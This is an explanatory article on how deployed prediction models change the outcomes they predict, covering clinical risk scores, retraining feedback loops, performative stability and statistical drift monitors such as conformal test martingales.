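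The calibration theorem needs a correction when there are more than two groups. The proof in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint relies on the two groups having different scores. If different kinds of patients share a score, gains and losses in survival can cancel out. Suppose half of group A would have a 20% chance of survival without treatment and the other half an 80% chance, perhaps because the treatment is dangerous for them. Withholding it from everyone in group A would cause 150 deaths and prevent 150 others, so survival in the group would stay at 50% and the model would look perfectly calibrated.

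*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) argues that decisions based on a calibrated model can harm subgroups even when they are harmless overall. It adds that calibration is usually impossible to confirm in practice, because many combinations of patient data produce a predicted probability that no other patient shares.

The cancellation requires a treatment that helps some patients and hurts others with the same score. If the treatment never makes anyone worse off and doctors follow the threshold strictly, deployment can only help the patients with a given score or only hurt them. In that case, if the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, no kind of patient was affected, no matter how many features the model uses or how doctors chose whom to treat in the past. Even without these conditions, calibration before and after deployment means that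 the total number of deaths hasn't changed, provided the mix of patients is the same.

### Checking for the problem before deployment

Most of these problems can be spotted before a model is used by asking what its predictions assume about treatment. A model built on ordinary hospital records usually predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they did before, which van Geloven and colleagues call risk under current care. For example, QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, and British doctors use it to decide who needs statins. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started taking statins during those ten years. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar patients later took the drug that the doctor is now deciding not to prescribe.

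Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't necessarily help. van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes into PREDICT, a New Zealand heart-risk model. Her predicted five-year risk was 15% if she was taking blood pressure medication and 11% if she wasn't. Telling her to stop taking it on this basis would be a serious mistake, because the people in the data who took the medication probably had health problems that the model didn't include.

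Before deploying a model, a hospital or other institution can work through these questions:

1. Who will do something differently because of the prediction? If nobody will, the model can't change its own results. King and Mertens trace typical self-fulfilling predictions to people who treat something as fixed when their own actions influence it.
2. What treatment does the prediction assume? It could be current care, no treatment, or treatment for everyone. van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs or heart. All 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, but 11 aimed to help doctors decide who should get it.
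3. Which patients will gain treatment and which will lose it, compared with today? The institution should list both groups, even if it describes the model as only an aid to doctors.
4. How much does the treatment help those patients? The best evidence comes from randomized trials that report results for similar patients. A poor predicted outcome doesn't show that treatment is futile. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies ECMO to patients with predicted survival below 10%, which could exclude transplant patients whom ECMO would save.
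5. Can the action change how people record the outcome? If the doctor who saw the score also decides whether the patient "deteriorated", the score may influence the verdict. Someone who hasn't seen it should decide.
6. Which way should each measure move if the deployment helps, and which way if it harms? Staff should write this down in advance. The hospital in the first example would then expect its positive predictive value to fall towards 20%, and wouldn't take the fall as proof of failure.
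7. Will the log keep every prediction, the threshold in force and what staff did next? Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that researchers can't estimate the effect of predictions that nobody recorded.
8. How strong is the effect likely to be, and how bad would the consequences be? Fybish and Susnjak propose choosing the level of safeguards by these two factors together. A film recommendation may strongly influence what people watch without doing much damage, whereas even a weak effect on decisions about life support could be serious.

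If the answers leave doubt about whether predictions change outcomes, an institution can sometimes test it directly. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone builds the model, then comparing the outcomes of people who received different predictions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference must come from the predictions. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

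N = 3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

This method gives a sample size of about 20 people per group if survival is 50% with one prediction and 20% with the other, and about 4,800 if the rates are 50% and 48%. These numbers are low, because a test of this size would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people. The method also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way, so it could miss harm to some people if benefits to others cancel it out.

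Random predictions would be indefensible where doctors already know that the treatment saves lives, because some patients would go without it for the sake of the test. The hospital also hardly needs the test in that case, because a prediction that decides who gets an effective treatment changes who survives.

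## Retraining on outcomes the system helped to produce

Patients, treatments and record-keeping change, so developers usually refit a model on newer data from time to time. This works well unless the old model affected the outcomes in that data, in which case refitting can remove the evidence that the old model was doing harm.

The survival model in the previous section predicted that 50% of group A would survive, but only 20% did once the hospital withheld treatment. Suppose the hospital treats this 30-point gap as ordinary error and refits the model on the past year's patients. The new version predicts 20% for group A and 80% for group B, and the next year exactly those percentages survive. The model is now perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is still 0.80. The hospital still loses 300 patients a year whom treatment would have saved, but comparing predictions with outcomes no longer reveals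 a problem.

Refitting also makes the policy harder to reverse. If the treatment becomes less scarce and the hospital lowers its threshold from 60% to 40%, the original model would put group A above the new threshold, but the refitted model keeps them below it. Mixing old and new records only delays the problem. With equal numbers of each, the model predicts 35% for group A, so the gap shrinks to 15 points, and each further year of records from untreated patients shrinks it more.

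Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same sequence for ECMO. A model trained on data from 2015–20 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so from 2020 to 2025 such patients go without it and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for 2025–30. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how small an error can start the process, since the first prediction was only one percentage point below the cutoff.

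Chance alone could produce an error of that size. If 12% of these patients truly survive with ECMO, a sample of 100 will contain nine or fewer survivors about 23% of the time. The hospital would then stop offering them ECMO and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the hospital keeps treating these patients and can correct it from their outcomes. Retraining therefore tends to fix overestimates of survival but preserve underestimates.

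### When prevented cases come back

A warning model goes wrong in a different way, because successful treatment makes high-risk patients look safer than they would be without it. In the hospital example, treatment halved the deteriorations among patients with an alert, so a refitted model estimates their average risk at 20%, although it would be 40% without treatment.

Suppose the 2,000 patients with alerts consist of 1,000 high-risk patients, 60% of whom would deteriorate untreated, and 1,000 moderate-risk patients, 20% of whom would. The model gives an alert when the predicted risk is above 15%. After a season of treatment, the observed risks are 30% and 10%, so the refitted model stops giving alerts for the moderate-risk group. Staff no longer give these patients early treatment, and 100 more of them deteriorate. Their observed risk is then back to 20%, so the next refit restores the alerts.

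| Season | Predicted risk, moderate group | Alert? | Observed risk, moderate group | Deteriorations in the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 10% | 600 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 20% | 700 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 10% | 600 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 20% | 700 |

The prediction for the moderate group is wrong by a factor of two every season. The usual measures also improve while outcomes get worse. In the second season, the share of alerts followed by a deterioration rises from 20% to 30%, although 100 more patients deteriorate.

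Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this pattern in general. They call it naive updating when someone fits a new score to the latest outcomes and swaps it in for the old one, ignoring the old score's influence. Let h(ρ) be a patient's actual risk once doctors have acted on a score of ρ. If the new score fits the data exactly, then

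next score = h(current score)

A higher score prompts more treatment, so h falls as ρ rises, and exactly one score stays the same after updating. Whether updating reaches that score depends on how strongly doctors respond. If the slope of h there is −1 or steeper, the scores eventually alternate between two values, unless they started at that score. An alert threshold is an extreme case, because a small change in the score can switch treatment on or off.

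With a gentler response, the scores settle, but they can settle at a level that leaves patients worse off. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 60%, and doctors remove a share of the risk equal to the score. The first score of 60% leads them to cut the patient's risk to 24%. The refitted score is 24%, so the next such patient gets much less treatment and has a risk of 46%. Later rounds give 33% and 40%, and the process settles at 37.5%. The score then accurately predicts the risk that remains after treatment, but that risk is higher than the 24% under the first score.

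Liley and colleagues also show that naive updating can make a better modelling method look worse. In their simulation, the first score is crude and sorts patients into only two risk levels. Its replacement is a logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the true risk. The figures are the average distance between predicted and actual risk, in percentage points:

| Model and data | Average error |
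|---|---|
| Crude score, no interventions | 12.4 |
| Better model, no interventions | 5.6 |
| Better model, fitted after doctors acted on the crude score | 19.7 |

Doctors in the simulation lowered a risk factor in the patients the crude score placed in the upper group and let it rise in the others. Patients just above the cutoff ended up much safer than patients just below it, and a smooth formula can't fit such a jump. A hospital that saw the error rise from 12.4 to 19.7 points might go back to the crude score. Liley and colleagues advise fitting both kinds of model to the same new data before blaming the new method. They built the example to prove that this can happen, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

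### When errors become training labels

In both examples, the first model was accurate before anyone used it. Real models also make mistakes, and retraining can make those mistakes look like facts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. If the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician followed the prediction, the simulation assumed that the patient received only palliative care and died. The next version then trained on that death as if it had been unavoidable.

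The number of false labels can be large because most patients survive. If 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, a model with a false positive rate of 20% wrongly predicts death for 180 of them. If clinicians always follow the model, the new data contain 280 deaths, and the model's errors caused 180 of them.

In the simulation, the false positive rate rose with each update, while AUC on an untouched set of test patients remained stable. The ranking of patients hardly changed, but the threshold for predicting death moved, so the model wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors. The simulated engineers reset the threshold after every update to keep the false positive rate at 20%, but they measured that rate partly on the false labels.

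Adam and colleagues compared clinicians who followed the model 50% to 100% of the time, and the false positive rate rose faster the more they followed it. The researchers kept each level of reliance fixed, but ward staff who became complacent would rely on the model more over time. They also tested having clinicians rely less on the model as its false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest. Clinicians' trust depended on the false positive rate among the original patients, which fell as the random forest's threshold rose, so they trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients.

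The simulation also showed that both updating a model and leaving it unchanged can hurt its performance. A model trained on the earliest patients and never updated did much worse over the next two decades than one updated on correct labels, but better than one updated on labels altered by that model's own errors.

A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), extends the work to neural networks and to data on income and credit risk. In its experiments, complex models deteriorated faster than simple ones when errors were common, because they fit the false labels better. Silent trials, in which a model runs without anyone seeing its output, can't detect the problem because hidden predictions don't affect the labels. The paper also compared two ways of halving the number of errors that reach the training data. Having people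 overrule a random half of the model's errors worked better than making the model more cautious, because random correction removes some confident errors while caution removes only borderline ones.

These results are deliberately close to a worst case. Both papers assume that every wrong prediction of death comes true if clinicians follow it, and the second assumes in most of its experiments that they always do. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect for a warning model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and asked clinicians how they had responded. The simulation closest to the model's observed performance assumed that an alert saved about one in ten of the patients who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. In that simulation,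 each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the changes added up over time. Retraining this model once on contaminated data would probably do little damage, but a hospital that retrains it every few months may have done more by the tenth time.

Both groups found that leaving suspect cases out of the training data helped. Colacci and colleagues removed patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. This can preserve the ranking of patients but distort the probabilities. In the hospital example, it would remove 1,600 of the 2,000 patients with alerts, leaving only the 400 who deteriorated. A model refitted on that season alone would put such patients' risk at 100%, when their untreated risk is 40%. In a 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues tried to identify individual false labels, but none of the methods did better than chance on the credit data.

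### The mathematics of repeated retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out a general theory of retraining in 2020. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, z for a case with its outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on that case. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when people use model θ. The model's true average loss in use, its performative risk, is

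PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining takes the data that the current model θₜ produced and finds the best model for them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR(θ). Retraining compares candidate models on the same data, whereas finding the optimum requires accounting for the different data each candidate would produce.

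*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group's default rate is 10% plus half of whatever rate the bank predicts. The first model, fitted to loans from before the bank used predictions, predicts 10%. Once the bank acts on that, 15% default. Repeated retraining raises the prediction to 15%, then 17.5%, then 18.75%, approaching 20%. At 20% the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but the prediction causes half of the defaults.

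Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if

ε < γ / β

where

- ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model.
- γ is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β is how strongly a change in the data can pull on the parameters.

Convergence therefore requires that people's responses to the model be weak relative to how strongly the data determine the parameters. If the bank measures loss by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Since ε is 0.5, each change in the prediction is half the size of the last. This guarantee doesn't apply to hospitals that treat patients according to a threshold, because a tiny change in a prediction can cause a large change in the outcome.

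Another model would do better than the stable one, even by the bank's own measure, average squared error. When the stable model predicts a 20% default rate, 20% of borrowers default and the error is 0.16. If the model predicted 0%, only 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. The optimal model is badly calibrated, and retraining would immediately move the bank away from it.

Stable models can be much worse than this. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that the only stable model can be the one with the highest possible performative risk, even when the convergence condition holds. The abstract formula in their proof can also describe a bus company. Let θ be the share of the full timetable that the company runs, and suppose demand is z = 0.75θ because frequent buses attract passengers. The company's net benefit is θz − θ²/2.

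With a full bus timetable, demand is 0.75 and the benefit is 0.25. A planner who treats demand as fixed calculates that cutting service to 75% would raise the benefit to about 0.28. But the cut drives passengers away, and the benefit falls to 0.14. The planner refits the forecast to the new demand and cuts service to 56%, and the benefit falls to 0.08. Each cut looks like an improvement when the planner calculates its effect from the latest data. The process ends with no buses and no passengers, which makes the forecast of no demand correct.

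When people respond weakly to a model, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them, though Miller and colleagues point out that the bound is too loose to rule anything out in cases like this one. Stability is also much easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking it takes only one refit on the model's own data, whereas confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing what data every other possible model would have produced.

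Even the optimal model may be bad for the people it affects, because "optimal" only means that it minimises the loss the developer chose. In the earlier example with a 40% treatment threshold, predictions of 50% and 20% for group A both came true, so both are stable. The 20% prediction is optimal because its average squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the 50% prediction, but it causes 300 more deaths. Its error is lower because the outcome is easier to predict when most of the patients die.

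### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing is the best-known example of this loop outside medicine. Extra patrols raise an area's recorded crime, and if the police department uses those records to direct later patrols, the predictions will appear to confirm themselves. As Adam and colleagues describe, Ensign and colleagues studied this in 2018 with a Pólya urn, a model in which an urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, colored by area. The color of the ball drawn determines where the next patrol goes, and if that patrol discovers a crime, another ball of the same color is added. In this model, even if the crime rates in two areas differ only slightly, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

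If the rates are equal, chance determines how patrols are divided between the areas. An urn that starts with one ball of each color is equally likely to end up at any split, so a few early discoveries could lead to one area getting 90% of the patrols.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 11% of the time in one area and 10% in the other, and the department starts with equal records for the two areas. If it uses only the latest round of discoveries to assign patrols, the first area's share of patrols passes 60% after five rounds and 90% after 24. If it adds up all past discoveries, as the urn does, the first area's record must grow about 86-fold before its share reaches 60%, and more than 30-billion-fold before it reaches 90%. When the difference in crime is small, a runaway loop is therefore a realistic concern mainly if the department discards old data.

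The result also depends on counting only the crimes that patrols discover. Suppose residents of the two areas report 55 and 50 crimes in each round, and 100 patrols add the few they find. The first area's share of patrols then settles at 52.6%, close to its 52.4% share of crime. But reports can be biased too. If residents of the second area reported only 25 of their 50 crimes, the first area would get 69% of the patrols, and the missing reports would account for nearly all of the excess over its share of crime. The urn model also keeps crime rates fixed, whereas real patrols may deter crime.

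Adam and colleagues note that the urn's solutions don't carry over to models that use detailed information about each patient. But the general mechanism does occur in deployed systems. For example, a 2020 analysis by Malik, which they cite, found that home-price estimates on the real-estate website Zillow amplified their own errors and pushed prices up when the estimates were too high.

### Breaking the loop

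Retraining is safe from this problem if nobody acts on the predictions. Otherwise, the developer needs some information that the model hasn't shaped.

The most direct source of data for retraining is outcomes that the model did not influence. If the hospital withholds the warning model's alerts for a random tenth of its patients, about 200 of those patients would otherwise have set off an alert, and about 80 of the 200 will deteriorate. A model refitted on this group will estimate their untreated risk at 40%. However, alerts would have prevented about 40 of those deteriorations. For the survival model, the equivalent is to ignore the score for some patients and allocate their treatment by lottery. The results would show that half of the treated patients in group A survive.

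*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a developer can combine data from before and after deployment to estimate what the risk would be without the model. The resulting model is performatively stable, because repeating the procedure gives the same estimate. It doesn't minimise performative risk, because it still predicts 40% for patients even when only 20% of them deteriorate after treatment, but the 40% estimate is more useful for deciding whom to treat.

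Developers also need records of what staff did, because otherwise they can't tell a patient who was never in danger from one whom treatment saved. Researchers quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* recommend that health systems track every patient whom a model's predictions affected. They warn that one model can also disrupt others. For example, if sepsis alerts save lives, a separate model trained on the same records to predict deaths will give septic patients a fairly low risk. Records alone aren't enough, though, because once the hospital stops treating group A, even a perfect log contains no new treated patients from that group.

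Finally, developers can keep a set of reference data from before deployment and never replace it. If a refitted model predicts 20% survival for group A, but half of the group A patients in the reference data survived, someone has to explain the difference before the new version goes live. Keeping the old data in the training set also helps. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, a model with 100 original cases saw its false positive rate rise from 5% to 25% after 40 new cases. With 1,000 original cases, the rate was still 5% after 440 new ones. In the 2022 paper, frequent updates did little extra harm if developers kept all the earlier data, but did more if they trained only on recent data.

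Reference data go out of date, so a gap between prediction and outcome may come from a change in the patients and not from the model. Liley and colleagues describe naive updating as the mistake of attributing every inaccuracy to such outside changes, when the model's own use causes some of them. A hospital that can't tell the two causes apart may do better to keep the old model while it investigates, because the gap then stays visible.

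## Detecting changed data before outcomes are known

Institutions can compare an AI system's predictions with outcomes only once the outcomes are known, and many wait a long time for them. The system keeps making decisions during this wait, which Solozobov (2026) calls the blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. A bank usually learns that a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when the customer complains. Insurers may wait months, and doctors years.

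Before outcomes are known, staff can still monitor the inputs, the system's outputs, its stated confidence, and early substitutes for the final outcome, such as complaints. Unlike the record of which patients deteriorated, a patient's readings at the time of an alert can't be distorted by the treatment that follows, though later readings can be.

### Comparing old and new data

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, an analyst divides a feature into bands and compares each band's share of the old data, r, with its share of the new data, q:

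PSI = the sum over all bands of (q − r) × ln(q / r)

Suppose the hospital in the running example opens its ward for patients over 80:

| Age | Share last year | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 50 to 79 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 80 and over | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.171 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. This hospital would fall below that threshold, even though its share of the oldest patients is two and a half times what it was. Solozobov points out that the rule has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. The rule also ignores sample size. With ten equal bands and only 50 new patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of nearly 0.2.

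The hospital can calculate the same index for the model's risk scores, which avoids some pointless alarms about input changes that don't affect the scores.

A two-sample test accounts for sample size by calculating how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the shares of old and new cases below each value and uses the largest gap. In the table, 90% of last year's patients were under 80, compared with 75% of this month's, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 500 patients in each group, chance produces a gap above about 9 points only 5% of the time, so 15 points is strong evidence of a change. With 100 in each group, the cutoff is about 19 points, so the same gap is only weak evidence.

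Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose most patients with a fast pulse used to have a fever, and now most don't, but the total numbers with a fast pulse and with a fever are the same as before. An analyst can detect such a change by mixing equal numbers of old and new records and training a classifier on half of them to tell which are which. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time on the other half. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this kind of test, and judges the result by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times to find what accuracy chance would produce.

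An accuracy of 60% on 500 held-back records would be more than four standard errors above chance. An accuracy of 51% on 100,000 records would be more than six standard errors above chance, but a difference that small may not matter. With enough data, these tests will nearly always find some change.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the hospital tests 50 features every day at the 5% level. Even if nothing ever changes, it should expect

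50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day

or more than 900 a year. If the features are independent, only about 8% of days will pass without one. Testing at the 0.1% level cuts the total to about 18 a year, but makes real changes harder to detect.

Reducing the number of features doesn't fully solve the problem, because the hospital also repeats the test every day. A single feature tested daily at the 5% level still produces about 18 false alarms a year. An ordinary test limits the chance of a false alarm each time it is run, but someone running a monitor wants to limit the chance of ever getting one.

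### Betting that something has changed

Conformal test martingales provide that kind of limit. *Retrain or not retrain* proposed using them to detect when a model needs retraining. An imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the data have not changed, and the gambler's winnings measure the evidence against that claim.

1. The analyst chooses a formula that gives every case a strangeness score. It could be the model's uncertainty about a patient, or the distance between the patient's readings and those of the most similar earlier patient.
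2. The analyst ranks each new case against the others. Its conformal p-value is the share of all cases, including itself, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If a new patient joins 99 earlier ones and four of them are stranger, the p-value is between 4% and 5%. If nothing has changed, the new patient is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
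3. The gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1, bets on the next p-value before seeing it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. A bet on low p-values uses ε = −1, so the multiplier is 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a set level, such as 100.

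If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If new patients become stranger, low p-values become common and the wealth grows quickly. If every p-value were 0.2, the wealth would grow by 30% per patient and pass 100 after 18 patients. Real p-values vary, so detection takes longer.

An alarm level of 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. To see why, imagine a large number of hospitals where nothing has changed, each with a gambler who starts with 1 and stops playing on reaching 100. The game is fair, so the gamblers' average wealth can't rise above 1. Nobody's wealth can be negative, so if more than 1% of the gamblers had reached 100, the average would be above 1, which is impossible. This holds however long they play, so the 1% limit applies after a week or after 20 years. Mathematicians call this result Ville's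 inequality.

The hospital can also run a separate game for each of its 50 features. For parallel tests, Choi (2026) recommends an existing procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, though the test in that paper, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, uses true outcomes. With 50 games and a limit of 5%, a single feature needs a wealth of 1,000 to count as an alarm on its own, but ten features that each reach 100 all count.

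The guarantee assumes that if nothing has changed, the order of the cases carries no information. This assumption fails from the start at a hospital whose weekend patients differ from its weekday patients. That difference may set off an alarm, even though it is already known.

### Keeping new data out of the reference set

The standard version of this method adds each new case to the pool used for ranking later ones. After a shift, the pool fills up with shifted cases, which makes further shifted cases look normal.

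Suppose 300 patients arrive before a change, and every later patient is stranger than all of them. The first patient after the change gets a p-value close to 0. Once 300 changed patients have joined the pool, the next one is stranger than all the old patients but only about half of the new ones, so the average p-value is 150/600, or 0.25. After 2,700 changed patients, the average is 1,350/3,000, or 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected when nothing has changed. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) also splits the p-value into contributions from cases before and after the change.

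Early shifts are the hardest for this version to detect. If the shift is present from the first day and the pool starts empty, there are no unshifted cases to compare with. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that only a small fraction of these monitors detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, even when it began slightly later.

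Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, avoid the problem by ranking every new case against a fixed set of old ones. This creates a different difficulty, because any fixed set is slightly unrepresentative. If its patients happen to be a little less strange than usual, ordinary new patients will keep getting low p-values, and the gambler can grow rich although nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge the gambler a penalty on every bet, in proportion to

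√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of reference cases and δ is the accepted chance that the reference set is even less representative than the penalty allows for. With δ at 10%, the penalty term is about 0.04 for 1,000 reference cases and 0.12 for 100. The gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than this, so a small reference set hides small shifts. In the experiments the method needed about 500 reference cases to beat the standard version.

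The penalty also makes the method slow to detect late shifts. During a long period without a shift, the gambler keeps placing small losing bets, and has to win the money back after the shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this using scores that rose by one standard deviation. The median detection delay was 24 cases when the shift came immediately, but 216 when it came after 4,000 normal cases.

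Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so a gambler who begins just after the change has not lost anything before it. In a test where 8,000 clean photographs were followed by corrupted ones, this method had a median detection delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method.

Liu and colleagues also prove that some slowing is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A monitor with a 5% limit has to spread that 5% over an unlimited future, which leaves less and less for each later period. The detection delay must therefore grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift. A hospital that can tolerate occasional false alarms can avoid this by limiting their average frequency instead, and Prinster and colleagues provide a version that does so.

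The penalty is unnecessary. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) gives the exact odds of each rank when the reference set is fixed. These odds follow a Pólya urn, which researchers have also used to model police patrols, because a rank that has come up becomes more likely to come up again. With three reference scores, for example, there are four possible ranks, and the first new case has a 1 in 4 chance of each. If it takes the top rank, the next case has a 2 in 5 chance of doing the same. A gambler who bets against these odds can't profit just because the reference set is unrepresentative.

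Kuang and Xia compared the methods on corrupted photographs with very small reference sets. The table gives the number of corrupted images that each method needed before it had raised an alarm in 80% of trials:

| Clean reference images | Fixed set, exact odds | Growing set | Fixed set with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

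A small reference set limits how often a test can detect a change, even when the test uses exact odds. However many new cases arrive, the reference cases are the only evidence of what the data looked like before. Kuang and Xia's formula implies that with 20 reference cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, no test that works for every kind of data can detect a shift of half a standard deviation more than about 72% of the time, no matter how long it runs.

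The choice of bet also affects which shifts a monitor can detect. If scores spread out equally in both directions, the average rank doesn't change, and gamblers who bet only on higher or lower ranks win nothing. In Kuang and Xia's tests of such shifts, monitors using these bets detected almost none within 1,000 cases, while one that bet on more extreme ranks detected nearly all of them. Splitting the wealth equally between the two kinds of bet covers both kinds of shift and leaves at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned.

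### Harmful and harmless shifts

An alarm from any of these methods means that the data have changed, but the system may not have become less accurate. For example, a hospital might open one ward for patients over 80 and another for healthy people having knee surgery. Both would change the inputs, but the model could perform poorly on the first group and very well on the second.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors distinguish harmful shifts in data from harmless ones. They used models that learn a prediction task from a table of labelled examples without retraining. Of the 14 shifts they compared, seven were harmful, lowering accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test of whether two sets of data differ, caught six of the seven harmful shifts at least 90% of the time. But it also raised an alarm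 essentially every time on five of the seven harmless shifts, including one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

CALD, a method proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on old labelled cases while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict. If they are different enough, the model can achieve both, so unusually low error on the old cases signals a shift. With the better of the two models tested, CALD caught six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. It raised false alarms at most a quarter of the time on four of the harmless shifts, but every time on two others. The researchers used known shifted data to choose a setting for each test, which a hospital couldn't do in advance, though they report similar average detection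 with one fixed setting.

No monitor of this kind can perfectly distinguish harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. The harm depends on whether more cases now fall where the model makes mistakes, but the monitor responds to any shift in the cases, wherever it occurs.

WATCH handles harmless shifts by combining two monitors. One uses only inputs. The main one uses outcomes as well, and scores a case as strange if the prediction was far off. When the input monitor detects a change, the main monitor gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, so it can adapt to a changed mix of patients. The combination of alarms then suggests a cause:

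| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change in the mix of cases |
| Alarm | Alarm | Cases too different from past ones to adapt to |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

This diagnosis can be wrong, since two alarms could also mean that the mix of cases and their link to the outcome changed together.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a change that made the model's prediction ranges more reliable. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. Across three datasets, WATCH's average delay in detecting harmful concept drift was between 116 and 190 cases, compared with between 537 and 803 for the method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model*, which follows the error rate directly. These delays count cases whose outcomes are known, so if a bank waits three months for outcomes,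 its delays would be three months longer.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the system's current accuracy from unlabelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common method, which reweights old cases with known outcomes to match the new mix. Suppose the model's predictions are right for 90% of patients under 80 and 70% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 10% to 25%, the estimate falls from 88% to

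0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%

This goes further than a drift alarm because it estimates how much harm the shift does. But it assumes accuracy within each group hasn't changed, and it needs old cases that resemble the new ones.

Another method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) states that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should match its accuracy. If the model is 95% sure about 60 patients and 70% sure about another 40, it should be right on about 85 of the 100. Solozobov warns that the method fails under concept drift, because the model can stay confident in predictions that are now wrong. The estimate then tends to be too high as accuracy falls.

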